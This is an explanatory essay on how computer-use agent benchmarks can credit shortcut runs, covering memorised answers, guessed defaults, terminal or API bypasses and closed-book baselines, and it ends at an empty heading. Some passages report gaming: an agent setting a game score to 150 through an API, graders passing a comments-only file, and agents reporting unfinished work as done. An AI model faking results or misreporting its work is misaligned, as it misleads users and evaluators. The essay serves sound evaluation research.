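# Detecting computer-use agent runs that reach the right answer without using the interface

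## Computer-use agents, benchmarks and the problem of shortcut solutions

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by looking at the screen, or a text version of it, and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. The rule often checks only the outcome, such as whether the answer is right or the correct file is in the folder. A run can therefore earn full marks with a result that did not come from the interaction the benchmark claims to measure. Such a run is called a shortcut solution. In the simplest case, the model already knew or guessed the answer instead of reading it from the interface.

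*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) describes a run of this sort. A user asked what WebMD, a health-information site, says about burnout. The agent confidently replied that WebMD treats burnout as a genuine medical condition caused by stress and emotional exhaustion, and offers advice on coping with it. The screenshots show only keyword search results on loosely related subjects, such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement the agent attributed to WebMD does not appear in them.

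Nam and colleagues conclude that the model reconstructed the answer from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. This is an inference, since a screenshot cannot show where a sentence came from, but it is hard to think of another source. WebMD may well contain a similar statement, in which case the answer is correct and a grader that sees only the answer would pass it.

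The agent used the computer to reach a page of search results, but it didn't get its answer from that page. This raises the question of what must be true of a run for its correct answer to count as evidence of computer use.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a program (a "scaffold" or "harness") that connects its output to a browser or desktop. In the system that Nam and colleagues built, the program sends the model the user's request, a screenshot, a textual description of the page, and the list of actions so far. The model returns an action, such as a click, typing or a scroll. The program carries out the action in the browser, takes a new screenshot and sends the updated material back. These steps repeat until the model gives a final answer or the run meets a stopping condition.

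A trace is the full record of a run. It contains every observation, action and stated reason, as well as the final answer. Many papers call it a trajectory.

Giving the final answer is one of the actions available to the model, and nothing in the basic loop prevents the model from choosing it early. The model also receives the user's request alongside the screenshot at every step, so it can answer the request at any point without using the screenshot.

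### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark task has an instruction, a starting state, an action space, a step limit and a grader. OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong released in 2024, is a good example, partly because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has inspected all 361 of its tasks.

The instruction is an ordinary request, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please" in one OSWorld task. Some requests are vaguer, and Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often the hardest part of a task was working out what the instruction meant.

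The starting state is what the agent finds when the run begins. In OSWorld this is a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu Linux, sometimes with a blank desktop and sometimes with the relevant document already open. Nam and colleagues instead start each agent at a given address on a real website. Real websites change, which makes these tasks realistic but hard to repeat. About 10% of OSWorld tasks are also hard to repeat because they depend on live data from the internet.

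The action space is the set of actions an agent may take. An OSWorld agent writes short Python scripts that move the mouse and press keys. Other developers allow more. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions sent straight to the operating system, on a benchmark where the main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface. This choice affects what a score means. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, they scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost. When both methods are available, the one that avoids the screen may well be better value.

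A narrow action space does not always stop an agent from bypassing the graphical interface. Epoch AI saw models download Python packages for editing spreadsheets even when their scaffold included no tool for running code. It also judged that almost half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface. Whether such a route is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark claims to test.

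The step limit stops a run that is making no progress. Nam and colleagues set it at 50. OSWorld 2.0, a much harder successor to OSWorld, allows up to 500 steps because its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original. These limits set no minimum, so an agent that answers at the second step complies as fully as one that opens every relevant page. A short run may be efficient, or the agent may have answered without doing the work.

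In OSWorld, the grader is a script that decides whether a run succeeded by comparing the machine's final state with a target state, ignoring the steps in between. Good scripts are hard to write. One task presents a spreadsheet at 260% magnification and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the magnification went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an illegible 10% passes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) uses finer grading, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. This yields two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is, according to Epoch AI, the average fraction of checkpoints that a run satisfies.

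Most large developers now include these scores in their launch announcements. The best models once scored below 10% on OSWorld, where human testers in the original study scored about 72%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the top agent system at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, at 86.0%. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest entry listed in late November 2026 by Steel.dev, which tracks published results. It had a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model of that name, but on a subset of the tasks, so these figures cannot be used to rank the two models.

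### Answer tasks and state tasks

In an answer task, the agent has to report information, such as the price of a protection plan, the width of a sofa bed or what WebMD says about burnout. In a state task, it has to change something on the computer, for example by saving a file or submitting a form.

Recall threatens answer tasks most directly. These tasks are graded on a string of text, which a language model can produce without a screen. If the right string is in its weights, the model can write it at the first step. Knowledge of presentation software, however, can't by itself duplicate two slides in a particular file. Some action has to change the file, which afterwards either contains the new slides or doesn't.

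A state task can also contain an answer task. Epoch AI quotes an OSWorld task in which a film fan keeps a spreadsheet of films already seen, and the agent must add a sheet of the unseen films from the "IMDB Top 30 list", sorted by their ranking on IMDB, a film database. (Epoch AI's complaint is that nobody can tell which list this means.) The agent has to open the spreadsheet and create the sheet, which it can't do from memory. But a model trained on enough writing about films could recall the rankings without visiting IMDB, and the finished sheet might look exactly the same.

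About 8% of OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, typically because the application lacks the required feature. The correct response is to declare the task infeasible. An agent might discover this by going through the menus, know the software well enough to say so at once, or give up early and happen to be right. A grader that checks only the declaration would give the point in all three cases.

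Asking about facts that change offers some protection against answers recalled from memory. Nam and colleagues built their tasks around details such as prices, availability and the appearance of particular products, which a model cannot verify from memory at the time of the run. The model may still be right, for example if a price it learned in training has not changed.

### Outcome scoring and validity

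Outcome scoring means grading only the final answer or the final state, whatever the route to it. Nam and colleagues write it in a notation that makes the omission easy to see. Take a task *t* with user request *q*, trace *τ* and final answer *y*. Outcome success is then

*s*(*t*) = 1 if success(*q*, *y*) holds, and 0 otherwise.

The trace *τ* does not appear on the right-hand side, so two runs that end in the same answer get the same score, even if one agent read the answer off the page and the other never got past the search results. The score for a state task does not depend on the trace either, because the final state of the machine replaces *y*.

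Scoring the final state lets different valid solutions pass, which is why XLANG Lab and its collaborators do it in OSWorld 2.0. People do the same job by different routes, and a grader that required one sequence of clicks would fail agents for harmless differences. Final-state scoring is also convenient, because a script can check a file in moments, while a trace may run to hundreds of screenshots.

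Checking only the final result leaves out how the agent reached it, and the agent's closing message is a poor substitute. Artificial Analysis found that when the top models lost points in the office tests, they had mostly misread something on the page, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to recover some of this information, and uses language models to judge whether a run met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on that test, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The gap is not a count of shortcut runs, because the two tests measure different things, and an agent may miss a subgoal by making a mistake or by taking a legitimate route that nobody foresaw.

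How much shortcuts matter depends on the score's validity, which is the degree to which it supports a particular claim. Suppose an agent gets 80% on a set of answer tasks. The score is fairly good evidence that users will get correct answers to similar questions, and a user who only wants the answer may not care where it came from. It is weaker evidence that the agent can find things out from an unfamiliar website, because every run like the WebMD one inflates the figure. The inflation comes from questions whose answers were common enough to appear in training data, so the same agent is likely to do less well on a company's internal portal or a page that changed last week.

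Nam and colleagues therefore treat the outcome success rate as an upper bound on reliable performance. This seems right for shortcuts, since counting them can only raise the score. But graders can also fail correct runs. Epoch AI found a car-hire task in OSWorld whose grading script requires 12 PM pickup and return times, although the instruction gives only dates, so an agent could do everything the user asked and still fail. With enough graders like that, a benchmark could understate an agent's ability even if some of the agent's passes were shortcuts.

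The WebMD run lacks what this literature calls "grounding", a word that already had another meaning. "GUI grounding" (GUI stands for graphical user interface) means locating a button or field on the screen from a description such as "search button". Benchmarks such as ScreenSpot test this ability. Nam and colleagues instead write about "observable evidence grounding", which means that an answer can be traced to information the agent saw during the run. An agent can locate screen elements accurately and still give an answer that lacks this second kind of grounding.

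A grounding requirement counts an answer only if the run observed the information that supports it. This sense of grounding has nothing to do with finding buttons. The requirement is the obvious first reply to the question that the WebMD run raises, and it can lower scores substantially. Nam and colleagues applied a strict form, in which the answer's main claims must also stay within what the screenshots show, and the success rate of the strongest agent they tested fell from 83.2% to 48.6%.

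## Deciding which routes to an answer count as shortcuts

A grounding requirement suits some tests better than others. The WebMD user wanted to know what one website says, so an answer from the model's memory doesn't meet the request even when it is correct. If the user had asked only whether burnout is a medical condition, few people would mind where a correct answer came from. Evaluators therefore have to write down the claim that the score should support before they sort runs into genuine ones and shortcuts.

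Three claims cover most tests of computer-use agents:

- *Finishes the job*: a user who hands over a task like this gets the right result.
- *Can operate this interface*: the agent can work this software through its screen, as a person would.
- *Reports what is on this site now*: the agent's answer reflects the current contents of a particular source.

Suppose an agent gives the price of a sofa bed from memory, and the shop has not changed the price since the model was trained. The run is fair evidence that the agent finishes the job, but no evidence that it can operate the shop's website. It is also no evidence of the site's current contents, because the agent would have given the same price even if the shop had doubled it overnight.

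XLANG Lab had to decide task by task which solutions to accept in its OSWorld benchmark. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the lab repaired the benchmark after about 300 reported problems. In one task, models changed the background of VS Code, a code editor, by installing an extension. The lab had marked the task as infeasible because it had not thought of extensions. For some tasks with unforeseen solutions, the lab gave full marks for any of several results. For others, it narrowed the instruction with phrases such as "using only built-in features". Both repairs are reasonable, but the first suits a test of whether the agent finishes the job, while the second suits a test of whether it can use the program as it comes.

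### Answers that did not come from the screen

Recalling the answer is the simplest route, and the WebMD run is probably an example. How much an agent can recall depends on the task. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) documents the prompts for an early agent and includes two tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on reproducible test websites. In one, the agent has to find the best-selling product of 2022 in a test shop, which a model could hardly know unless the benchmark's answers leaked into its training data. In the other, it has to find a Hilton hotel near Pittsburgh Airport and the walking distance from there to the nearest locally owned supermarket. A model might well recall the hotel, but probably not the distance. OpenAI's prompts told the agent that everything it needed was on the provided websites, but a model can still answer from memory after being told this.

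When an agent lacks information, perhaps because a page failed to load or a setting was hard to find, it can also fill in the most common value as a plausible default. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, saw this in a three-week study of eight blind people who used an agent on their own Windows computers. Participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, and the agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. When asked for custom margins in Word, agents sometimes chose the preset "Normal" or "Narrow" instead of opening the dialog box for custom values. GPT-5 made such substitutions in 68 of its 597 unsuccessful attempts (11.4%).

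Those runs failed because the users wanted something unusual. If a user had wanted narrow margins, the same habit would have produced a correct document and nobody would have noticed. Studies of failed runs therefore miss lucky guesses. One weakness of current agents, according to *OSWorld2.0*, is that they "guess rather than ask the user". *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, puts 12 of 53 failures on mapping tasks in a category that covers both unsuitable methods and assumptions made in place of measurements. Neither counts the guesses that turned out right.

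In another route, the agent forms its answer first and browses only to confirm it. The trace looks legitimate because the agent searches for its answer, opens a page that contains it, and reports it. If the page supports the answer, the run meets a grounding requirement, and there is a good case for accepting it, since people also check their memory against sources. But such a search may be unlikely to find a different answer. An agent that believes a museum closes at five and searches for "museum closes at 5pm" will probably find a page that lists that time.

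*OSWorld-Science* describes a comparable case from image alignment, in which Claude Fable 5.1 aligned a radar image with an optical one using four reference points. It checked the fit on the same four points and found a mean error of about 2.8 pixels, but the error at 104 independent points was 216 pixels. The test for a browsing agent is whether it would have changed its answer if the page had shown something else, which we can rarely determine from a trace alone.

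### Knowing the software and knowing the answer

A test of computer use should allow procedural knowledge (how software works) and distinguish it from answer knowledge (the result of the particular task). An agent needs some prior knowledge to be useful, and a person who edits slides for a living isn't cheating by knowing that a right-click opens a menu or that slides can be duplicated.

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the procedural kind on its own. It divides this into interface knowledge, such as what a button does and whether it is active; interaction knowledge, such as when to double-click and what will happen next; and procedure knowledge, such as the order of steps and the signs that a task is finished. Its 3,483 multiple-choice and yes/no questions draw on 292 applications. Markings on the screenshots show the relevant element, so a model does not lose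 points for failing to find it. In one type of question, the model sees two successive screenshots and must identify the action that led from one to the other.

The best model tested, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, answered 73.3% of the questions correctly. It scored 95.5% on the order of steps but only 45.8% on the exact details of an action, such as where to click or how far to drag. Shi and colleagues also gave written plans to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for computer use. Plans written by o3 raised UI-TARS's success rate on desktop tasks from 24.8% to 30.8%, and plans written by human annotators raised it to 28.2%. These plans list menus and steps, which the agent still has to carry out on the screen.

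Shi and colleagues go further and call such knowledge necessary but not sufficient. They turned 39 of their questions into practical tasks, and none of five models completed a task after getting the matching question wrong. This is thin evidence for "necessary", because the models rarely completed tasks even when they had answered the matching question correctly. Two of the five completed none of those tasks, so their failures on the other tasks don't show that missing knowledge was the cause. The best model completed only 20% of them. These low rates are much stronger evidence for "not sufficient".

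Some test developers openly supply procedural knowledge. OpenAI gave its agent tips for each WebArena site, such as which menu of the shop's administration pages lists all customer reviews, but the agent still had to find the reviews. Procedural knowledge can be hard to separate from facts about the data. One tip mentions that the shop has operated since 2022, which helps in setting the dates of a report but is also a fact about the shop. A workable rule is to allow knowledge that would help equally with another user's data in the same software. This rule allows the location of the reviews menu but not the name of the best-selling product.

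Learned procedures can also be wrong for the current screen. Kodandaram and colleagues found that relying on them contributed to 102 of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts (17.1%), and to 9.6% of unsuccessful attempts across five models. Agents applied Word's procedures in OneNote, where they did not always work. When asked to insert a comment in Word, the model followed Microsoft's documented route through the Review tab, although the option was available under Home.

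Four annotators performed each task themselves, then labelled the traces independently. Their agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the role of memory is inferred from behaviour, and the boundary between categories is not sharp. For example, when the model looked for "Protect Document" under the wrong tab, the study counted this as an error in reading the interface, though misremembering the menu could produce the same click.

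A fourth route is to repeat from memory a series of clicks and keystrokes that worked before, without using the screen to choose them. The sequence fails when the menus have moved, as it did for some of the blind users. But if a benchmark resets every task to the same starting state, the menus stay where they were, and even a script that replayed recorded clicks without checking the screen could pass. Unlike an agent repeating a sequence, a competent user who expects a command under Review and doesn't find it there looks somewhere else.

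### Going around the graphical interface

The remaining route replaces the graphical interface with a terminal, a file or an API (an interface through which programs exchange data with a service). An agent that must add a column to a spreadsheet can edit the file with a few lines of Python, without using the spreadsheet program. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) gives a reason to expect this often: if a program can inspect the finished file, a program can in many cases also build it. OSWorld's scripts grade only the final state, so many of its tasks allow this route almost by design.

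Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. In some tasks the user explicitly asks for the terminal, for example to force-quit a frozen word processor "from the command line". In others the agent can use either route, such as installing a VS Code extension with one command or a few clicks. Even filling every blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value above it takes only a short script once the agent has established which file is open.

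One of Epoch AI's two reviewers categorised every task, the other gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the percentages reflect how often they agreed. These are judgements about what an agent could do, and Epoch AI did not count how often agents did it. It did note that models with code tools score considerably higher on the official leaderboard, and other researchers have tested this directly by running OSWorld from the command line alone. An agent could also find the public dataset online and download the finished file. That would be a shortcut under any claim worth making, but Epoch AI knew of no case of it.

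### The statistics runs in OSWorld-Science

*OSWorld-Science* shows how often agents take this route when the rules allow it. The benchmark has 146 tasks, 122 of which permit the command line. The paper looks closely at 20 statistics tasks, which 12 models attempted once each, for 240 runs in total. The test machine had Python, the statistical language R, and RStudio, a graphical workspace for R. In nine of the tasks, the agent could also use SAS Studio, which runs the commercial statistics package SAS in a browser. Its sign-in page was already on the screen, with the password saved.

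In 214 of the 240 runs, the agent never opened SAS Studio, RStudio or a graphical text editor. It worked in a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and in 31 of those runs it also opened an image or a PDF in a viewer. Of the 108 runs that began with the SAS page on screen, nine reached a working SAS session and one produced its answer with SAS. About 87% of all actions used the library that controls the mouse and keyboard, because the agents were typing into terminal windows, so a simple count of those actions would have suggested heavy use of the desktop.

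The authors sorted the runs by scanning the code the agents executed and the text they wrote. A click appears in the code only as a pair of coordinates, so this method would miss an application that an agent opened by clicking and never mentioned. The figure of 214 may therefore be slightly too high. The error is probably negligible for SAS, because two independent audits of all 108 traces found the same nine sessions. The authors classified 26 runs as using an application. They based four of those classifications on the agent's own narration, and they read those four runs in full.

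In 17 runs the agent named an application and rejected it in the same reply. The stated reasons concerned effort and reliability, such as the trouble of uploading files to the SAS service, and no agent argued that R or Python was the better statistical tool. Kimi K3 wrote, "I'll use the locally installed R for reliability: this is explicitly permitted," and it was right that R was permitted. Under the instructions for most of the SAS tasks, the agent was to use SAS unless it had a reason not to, but its grade did not depend on the choice. A model's explanation may not match the actual cause of its behaviour, but these explanations fit the incentives.

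Most of these runs are legitimate under the benchmark's own rules. They are good evidence that agents can do statistics on a computer, but almost none that they can operate SAS Studio. The grading of one task is harder to excuse. The task required a reusable routine, but the grader checked only that the file was at least 300 bytes long. It accepted a 639-byte file that contained only comments, and another that looked like SAS code although the numbers came from SciPy, a Python library. The comments-only file is a shortcut even for a user who cares only about the finished job, because it contains no working routine.

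In the statistics tasks, shell runs scored higher on average than application runs (0.86 against 0.63 out of 1), and a gap of 0.14 remained in comparisons within the same task. But agents used applications mostly on harder tasks, and some models used them much more than others, so the authors do not conclude that avoiding applications caused the higher scores. Scores were most clearly lower in runs where agents wrote code in a graphical text editor. The ten runs that used SAS Studio or RStudio had a median score of 1.

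A broader analysis of roughly 1,500 runs, controlling for model and task, tested whether five measures predicted full credit: the share of command-line steps, the share of steps with mouse actions, the amount of narration, the amount of thinking and the number of repeated replies. None did after correction for multiple testing. Successful runs do contain more command-line steps, but that seems to be because the models that succeed more often also use the command line more. This finding is about credit and doesn't show whether the runs were valid.

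Two linguistics tasks in the same benchmark require the agent to mark points in a sound recording in Praat, a phonetics program, without using scripts or terminal commands. Of 24 runs, 15 saved no file and only four earned full credit. The same 12 models averaged 0.84 in statistics, a score that would have poorly predicted their performance in Praat. The ban on scripts and commands may not explain the whole difference, because the Praat tasks also require precision, with some marks having to fall within two milliseconds of the correct point.

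### Whether going around the interface matters

Developers who favour code reason that the user wants the result. *CLI-Anything* calls the graphical interface the wrong default for many agents because it turns exact data into pixels for human eyes. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built an agent on a similar principle. It works mainly on files, application data and the underlying structure of web pages, and hands a subtask to a separate screen-using agent only when code is not enough. On OSWorld 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.8, it completed 26.9% of the tasks, against 20.6% for the same model working from screenshots, and cost about $8 per task instead of $72. The screen-using agent took part in 28 of the 108 tasks.

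Code can also reveal details of the work that the screen doesn't show. A spreadsheet cell may display 1,240 whether it contains a formula or a typed number, and the difference matters to a user who asked for a formula. Yang, Jian and colleagues also distinguish between knowing the software and knowing the answer. Their agent is allowed to use the model's knowledge of where common programs store data, but it still has to read the data.

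Their experiments also show that code alone is not enough. Without the screen-using agent, the average partial score was 45.9%, compared with 54.8% for the screenshot version. They expect no advantage from code in image editing, page layout or the appearance of charts. *CLI-Anything* also acknowledges that an agent may need the screen when a program cannot reach the software's data or check the result.

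Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) takes the other side. The company develops models that control graphical interfaces, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it gives specific examples. To book a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent one there directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in a similar way. The company concludes that agents bypassed most of the tasks, though it gives no count.

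Steelman Labs argues that some work can only be done through the interface, and that bypassing it can have side effects because the software was not designed for that. Both points seem right. For example, a booking form may check the dates or display a cancellation charge, and a direct request may skip both. The company also argues that clicking would be cheaper, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The *StateAct* system cut costs about ninefold while rarely using the screen, and Artificial Analysis also found code tools cheaper for office work. Present models may just be bad at clicking, and better ones might reverse the comparison, but Steelman Labs offers no cost figures to show this.

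Much of this disagreement goes away once each side states its claim. A customer who pays for completed bookings may be happy with a direct request. A company whose old in-house software has no API needs evidence that the agent can click, which runs completed through direct requests do not provide. Anyone who presents a score as a measure of interface skill should exclude such runs, or at least report how many there were. In one of Steelman Labs' examples, a task built around a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the recorded score to 150 through the API instead of playing. This case falls outside the dispute because a score set that way is false whether or not agents are required to use the interface.

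### Reporting the route with the score

The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard labels its entries by the channels available to the agent. In Yutori's copy of the official results, one column records whether the agent could run code as a step, called a coding action. Another records whether it received the accessibility tree, a text description of screen elements that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. A third marks systems that draw on several attempts at a task. A separate table lists only models with neither a coding action nor an accessibility tree.

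The labels affect how readers interpret the scores. Six of the ten highest entries on the full board had a coding action, including the leader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% from the screen alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a system with a coding action. That system may differ in other ways, so the nine-point gap can't all be attributed to coding, but a reader who saw only the higher score could easily attribute it to skill at using the interface.

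*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also separates general models from models trained for computer use, and both from "agentic frameworks", which organise one or more models into a workflow. A "No" in the coding column describes only what the developer gave the agent. The agent can still type commands into a terminal window, as the statistics agents did. Xie, Zhang and colleagues publish the traces of verified runs, so outsiders can check whether it did. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by explicitly including calls to software tools in what it measures.

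### Rulings for the five routes

The rulings below apply when the grader accepted the run's result and whoever runs the test chose one claim beforehand.

| Route | "Finishes the job" | "Can operate this interface" | "Reports what is on this site now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the answer | Counts, if real users' questions are as widely known as the test's | Shortcut | Shortcut, even if the answer is still true |
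| Filling a gap with a plausible default | Counts, if defaults are right about as often in real use as in the test | Shortcut, if the agent skipped the control or page that the task was testing | Shortcut |
| Forming the answer first and browsing only to confirm it | Counts | Counts, if the agent reached the page through the interface | Counts only if the page supports the answer and a different page would have changed it |
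| Repeating a remembered action sequence | Counts, if starting states vary in the test as they do in real use | Shortcut, if the actions did not depend on the screen; knowing where a menu is does not make a run a shortcut | Counts, if the agent read the answer from the page it reached |
| Using a terminal, file or API in place of the graphical interface | Counts, unless the agent faked the result or skipped a check the user needed | Shortcut, unless the terminal is the interface under test | Counts, if the data came from the live site and match what it shows its users |

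## Running the tasks without the screen

To apply these rulings, an evaluator has to know which route a run took, which often isn't clear from the trace. It is easier to start by estimating how much of the whole benchmark an agent could pass without looking at the screen. The evaluator takes something away from the agent, reruns the same tasks and compares the two scores. Researchers have used four versions of this test.

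| Baseline | What the evaluator removes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book run | All tools and all screen access | Model, thinking budget, question, answer format, grader |
| Search-only run | Everything on a website beyond the page that a search result opens | Tasks, grader |
| Blind replay | The model and its view of the screen; a script repeats recorded actions | Starting state, screen size, grader |
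| Command-line-only run | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard control | Model, thinking budget, instructions, starting state, grader |

### Closed-book runs

In a closed-book run, the model must answer the question without any tools or screen access. This works only for answer tasks.

The run without the screen has to use the same model that drives the agent, since models differ widely in what they can recall. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of search agents, DeepSeek gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieving anything. Qwen3-32B did so for 18.58%, so a baseline run with Qwen would have missed about half of what DeepSeek could answer from memory. The prompt should also require an answer, because if the model declines to guess, the test will miss things it can partly recall.

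One sample per question is too few, because a model may recall a fact on one attempt and miss it on the next. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@4 is useful for finding which questions the model could have answered from memory. The average over the four samples is a fairer comparison with an agent's single-attempt success rate, because pass@4 gives the model four chances and the agent only one.

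Four samples are still too few to judge any one question. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson score interval for small counts, because the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when every attempt fails. For *n* failures in *n* attempts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). The model's true recall rate could therefore be as high as 49% after four failures, and as high as 16% after 20.

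Taking more samples also makes it more likely that a model gets a question right by guessing. A model that guesses at random on a yes/no question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. If the evaluator requires at least three correct answers out of four, the chance of passing by guessing falls to 31%. With four equally likely options, the same rule cuts it from 68% to 5%.

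This rule doesn't catch a model that makes the same plausible guess every time. But whether the model guessed or recalled the answer often doesn't matter here, because a question it can answer either way is a poor test of the interface. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) treats memorized facts and easily guessable numbers as the same kind of leak. Its screening also requires that a model can solve each problem once it receives the key information. This is useful because a closed-book failure on a faulty question doesn't show that the question requires the interface.

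### Web agents that lost to a closed-book model

GPT-4-Turbo scored higher closed-book, without web access, than when it drove either of two web agents. For *ASSISTANTBENCH*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) collected 214 time-consuming web tasks, such as finding the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in one district of San Francisco in 2021. They ran the model closed-book, first with instructions alone and then with a worked example, and also used it to drive SeeAct and their own agent, SPA. The table gives percentages on the test set.

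| System | Accuracy | Tasks answered | Accuracy when it answered | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, instructions only | 16.5 | 53.6 | 30.7 | 6.1 |
| Closed-book, one worked example | 22.2 | 89.5 | 24.8 | 8.3 |
| SeeAct | 4.1 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 2.2 |
| SPA | 11.1 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
| SPA, with a closed-book answer whenever it gave none | 25.2 | 91.7 | 27.5 | 9.9 |

The closed-book runs scored higher mainly because they answered more often. The agents usually returned nothing, and when they did answer, they were about as accurate as the closed-book model. The best system in the table answered from memory whenever its browsing failed. This is a sensible way to raise the score under outcome scoring, and an agent trained on such scores could learn to do it.

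Lenient grading also accounts for part of the closed-book scores. For numbers, the grader gave partial credit to any answer within a factor of ten of the correct one, so an answer twice the correct value still earned about 0.70 out of 1. Yoran and colleagues had a similar problem with 31 questions from FanOutQA, a benchmark answerable from Wikipedia. Although they had removed every question that the closed-book model answered perfectly, it still had the highest accuracy of all the systems, at 40.9%, without a single exact answer. When a grader gives partial credit, the baseline should also include an exact-match score.

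### Searching or confirming

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies closed-book testing to much newer models. It tests search agents, which send queries to a search tool, receive text from web pages and can run Python code. These agents never operate a screen, so the percentages don't carry over to desktop tasks.

The authors first ran six models closed-book on four benchmarks, with four samples per question:

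- BrowseComp, which asks for hard-to-find facts on the web
- BrowseComp-ZH, its Chinese counterpart
- GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions

Across the 24 combinations, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp, and Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Seed 2.0's score is the least worrying of the three because Humanity's Last Exam is supposed to test expert knowledge.

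In closed-book tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% on BrowseComp and MiniMax scored 44.5%. With search, they scored 69.8% and 73.0%, gains of 49.4 and 28.5 points. *REDSearcher* (2026) argues that this gain is more informative than the final score. The paper presents a search agent that had the lowest score without tools among the agents compared.

The gain is also a flawed measure, because a model that already knows more answers has fewer left to find. DeepSeek gained 62% of the points it could still gain and MiniMax 51%, a much narrower gap than in the raw figures. In the closed-book runs, DeepSeek had thinking switched off, while several other models could think before answering. DeepSeek may therefore know more than its 20.4% score indicates, in which case the 49.4-point gain overstates what search added.

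To find out what the agents use search for, researchers tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. They deleted every document that supported a correct answer and left the irrelevant and superficially relevant ones. All six models did worse with this search tool than with no tool. Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it.

The authors conclude that agents form an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, then go wrong when they find no confirmation. The results fit this conclusion, but the two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book instructions were to make a best guess when uncertain, while the default search instructions were to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that withholds an answer it can't support is following a requirement to ground its answers.

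The traces give more direct evidence. In more than half of every model's queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% late in the runs. This isn't a fault in itself, but the models' neglect of supporting evidence is harder to excuse. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, they used that evidence within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

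The authors had annotators write 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these questions without search. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, and each scored 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones.

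The table shows the six models from the document-removal test. The first two columns are pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus, and the last two are averages over four runs with normal search.

| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents | BrowseComp | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
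| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |

The authors attribute the drop on the new questions to models no longer getting help from memory, and they expect the models that leaned on memory most to drop furthest. The results for these six models fit that expectation poorly. MiniMax had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1, yet its drop was slightly smaller (32.4 points against 34.1), so memory is probably not the whole explanation. The ranking of models on the new set was fairly similar to that on BrowseComp, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

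### One search and one click

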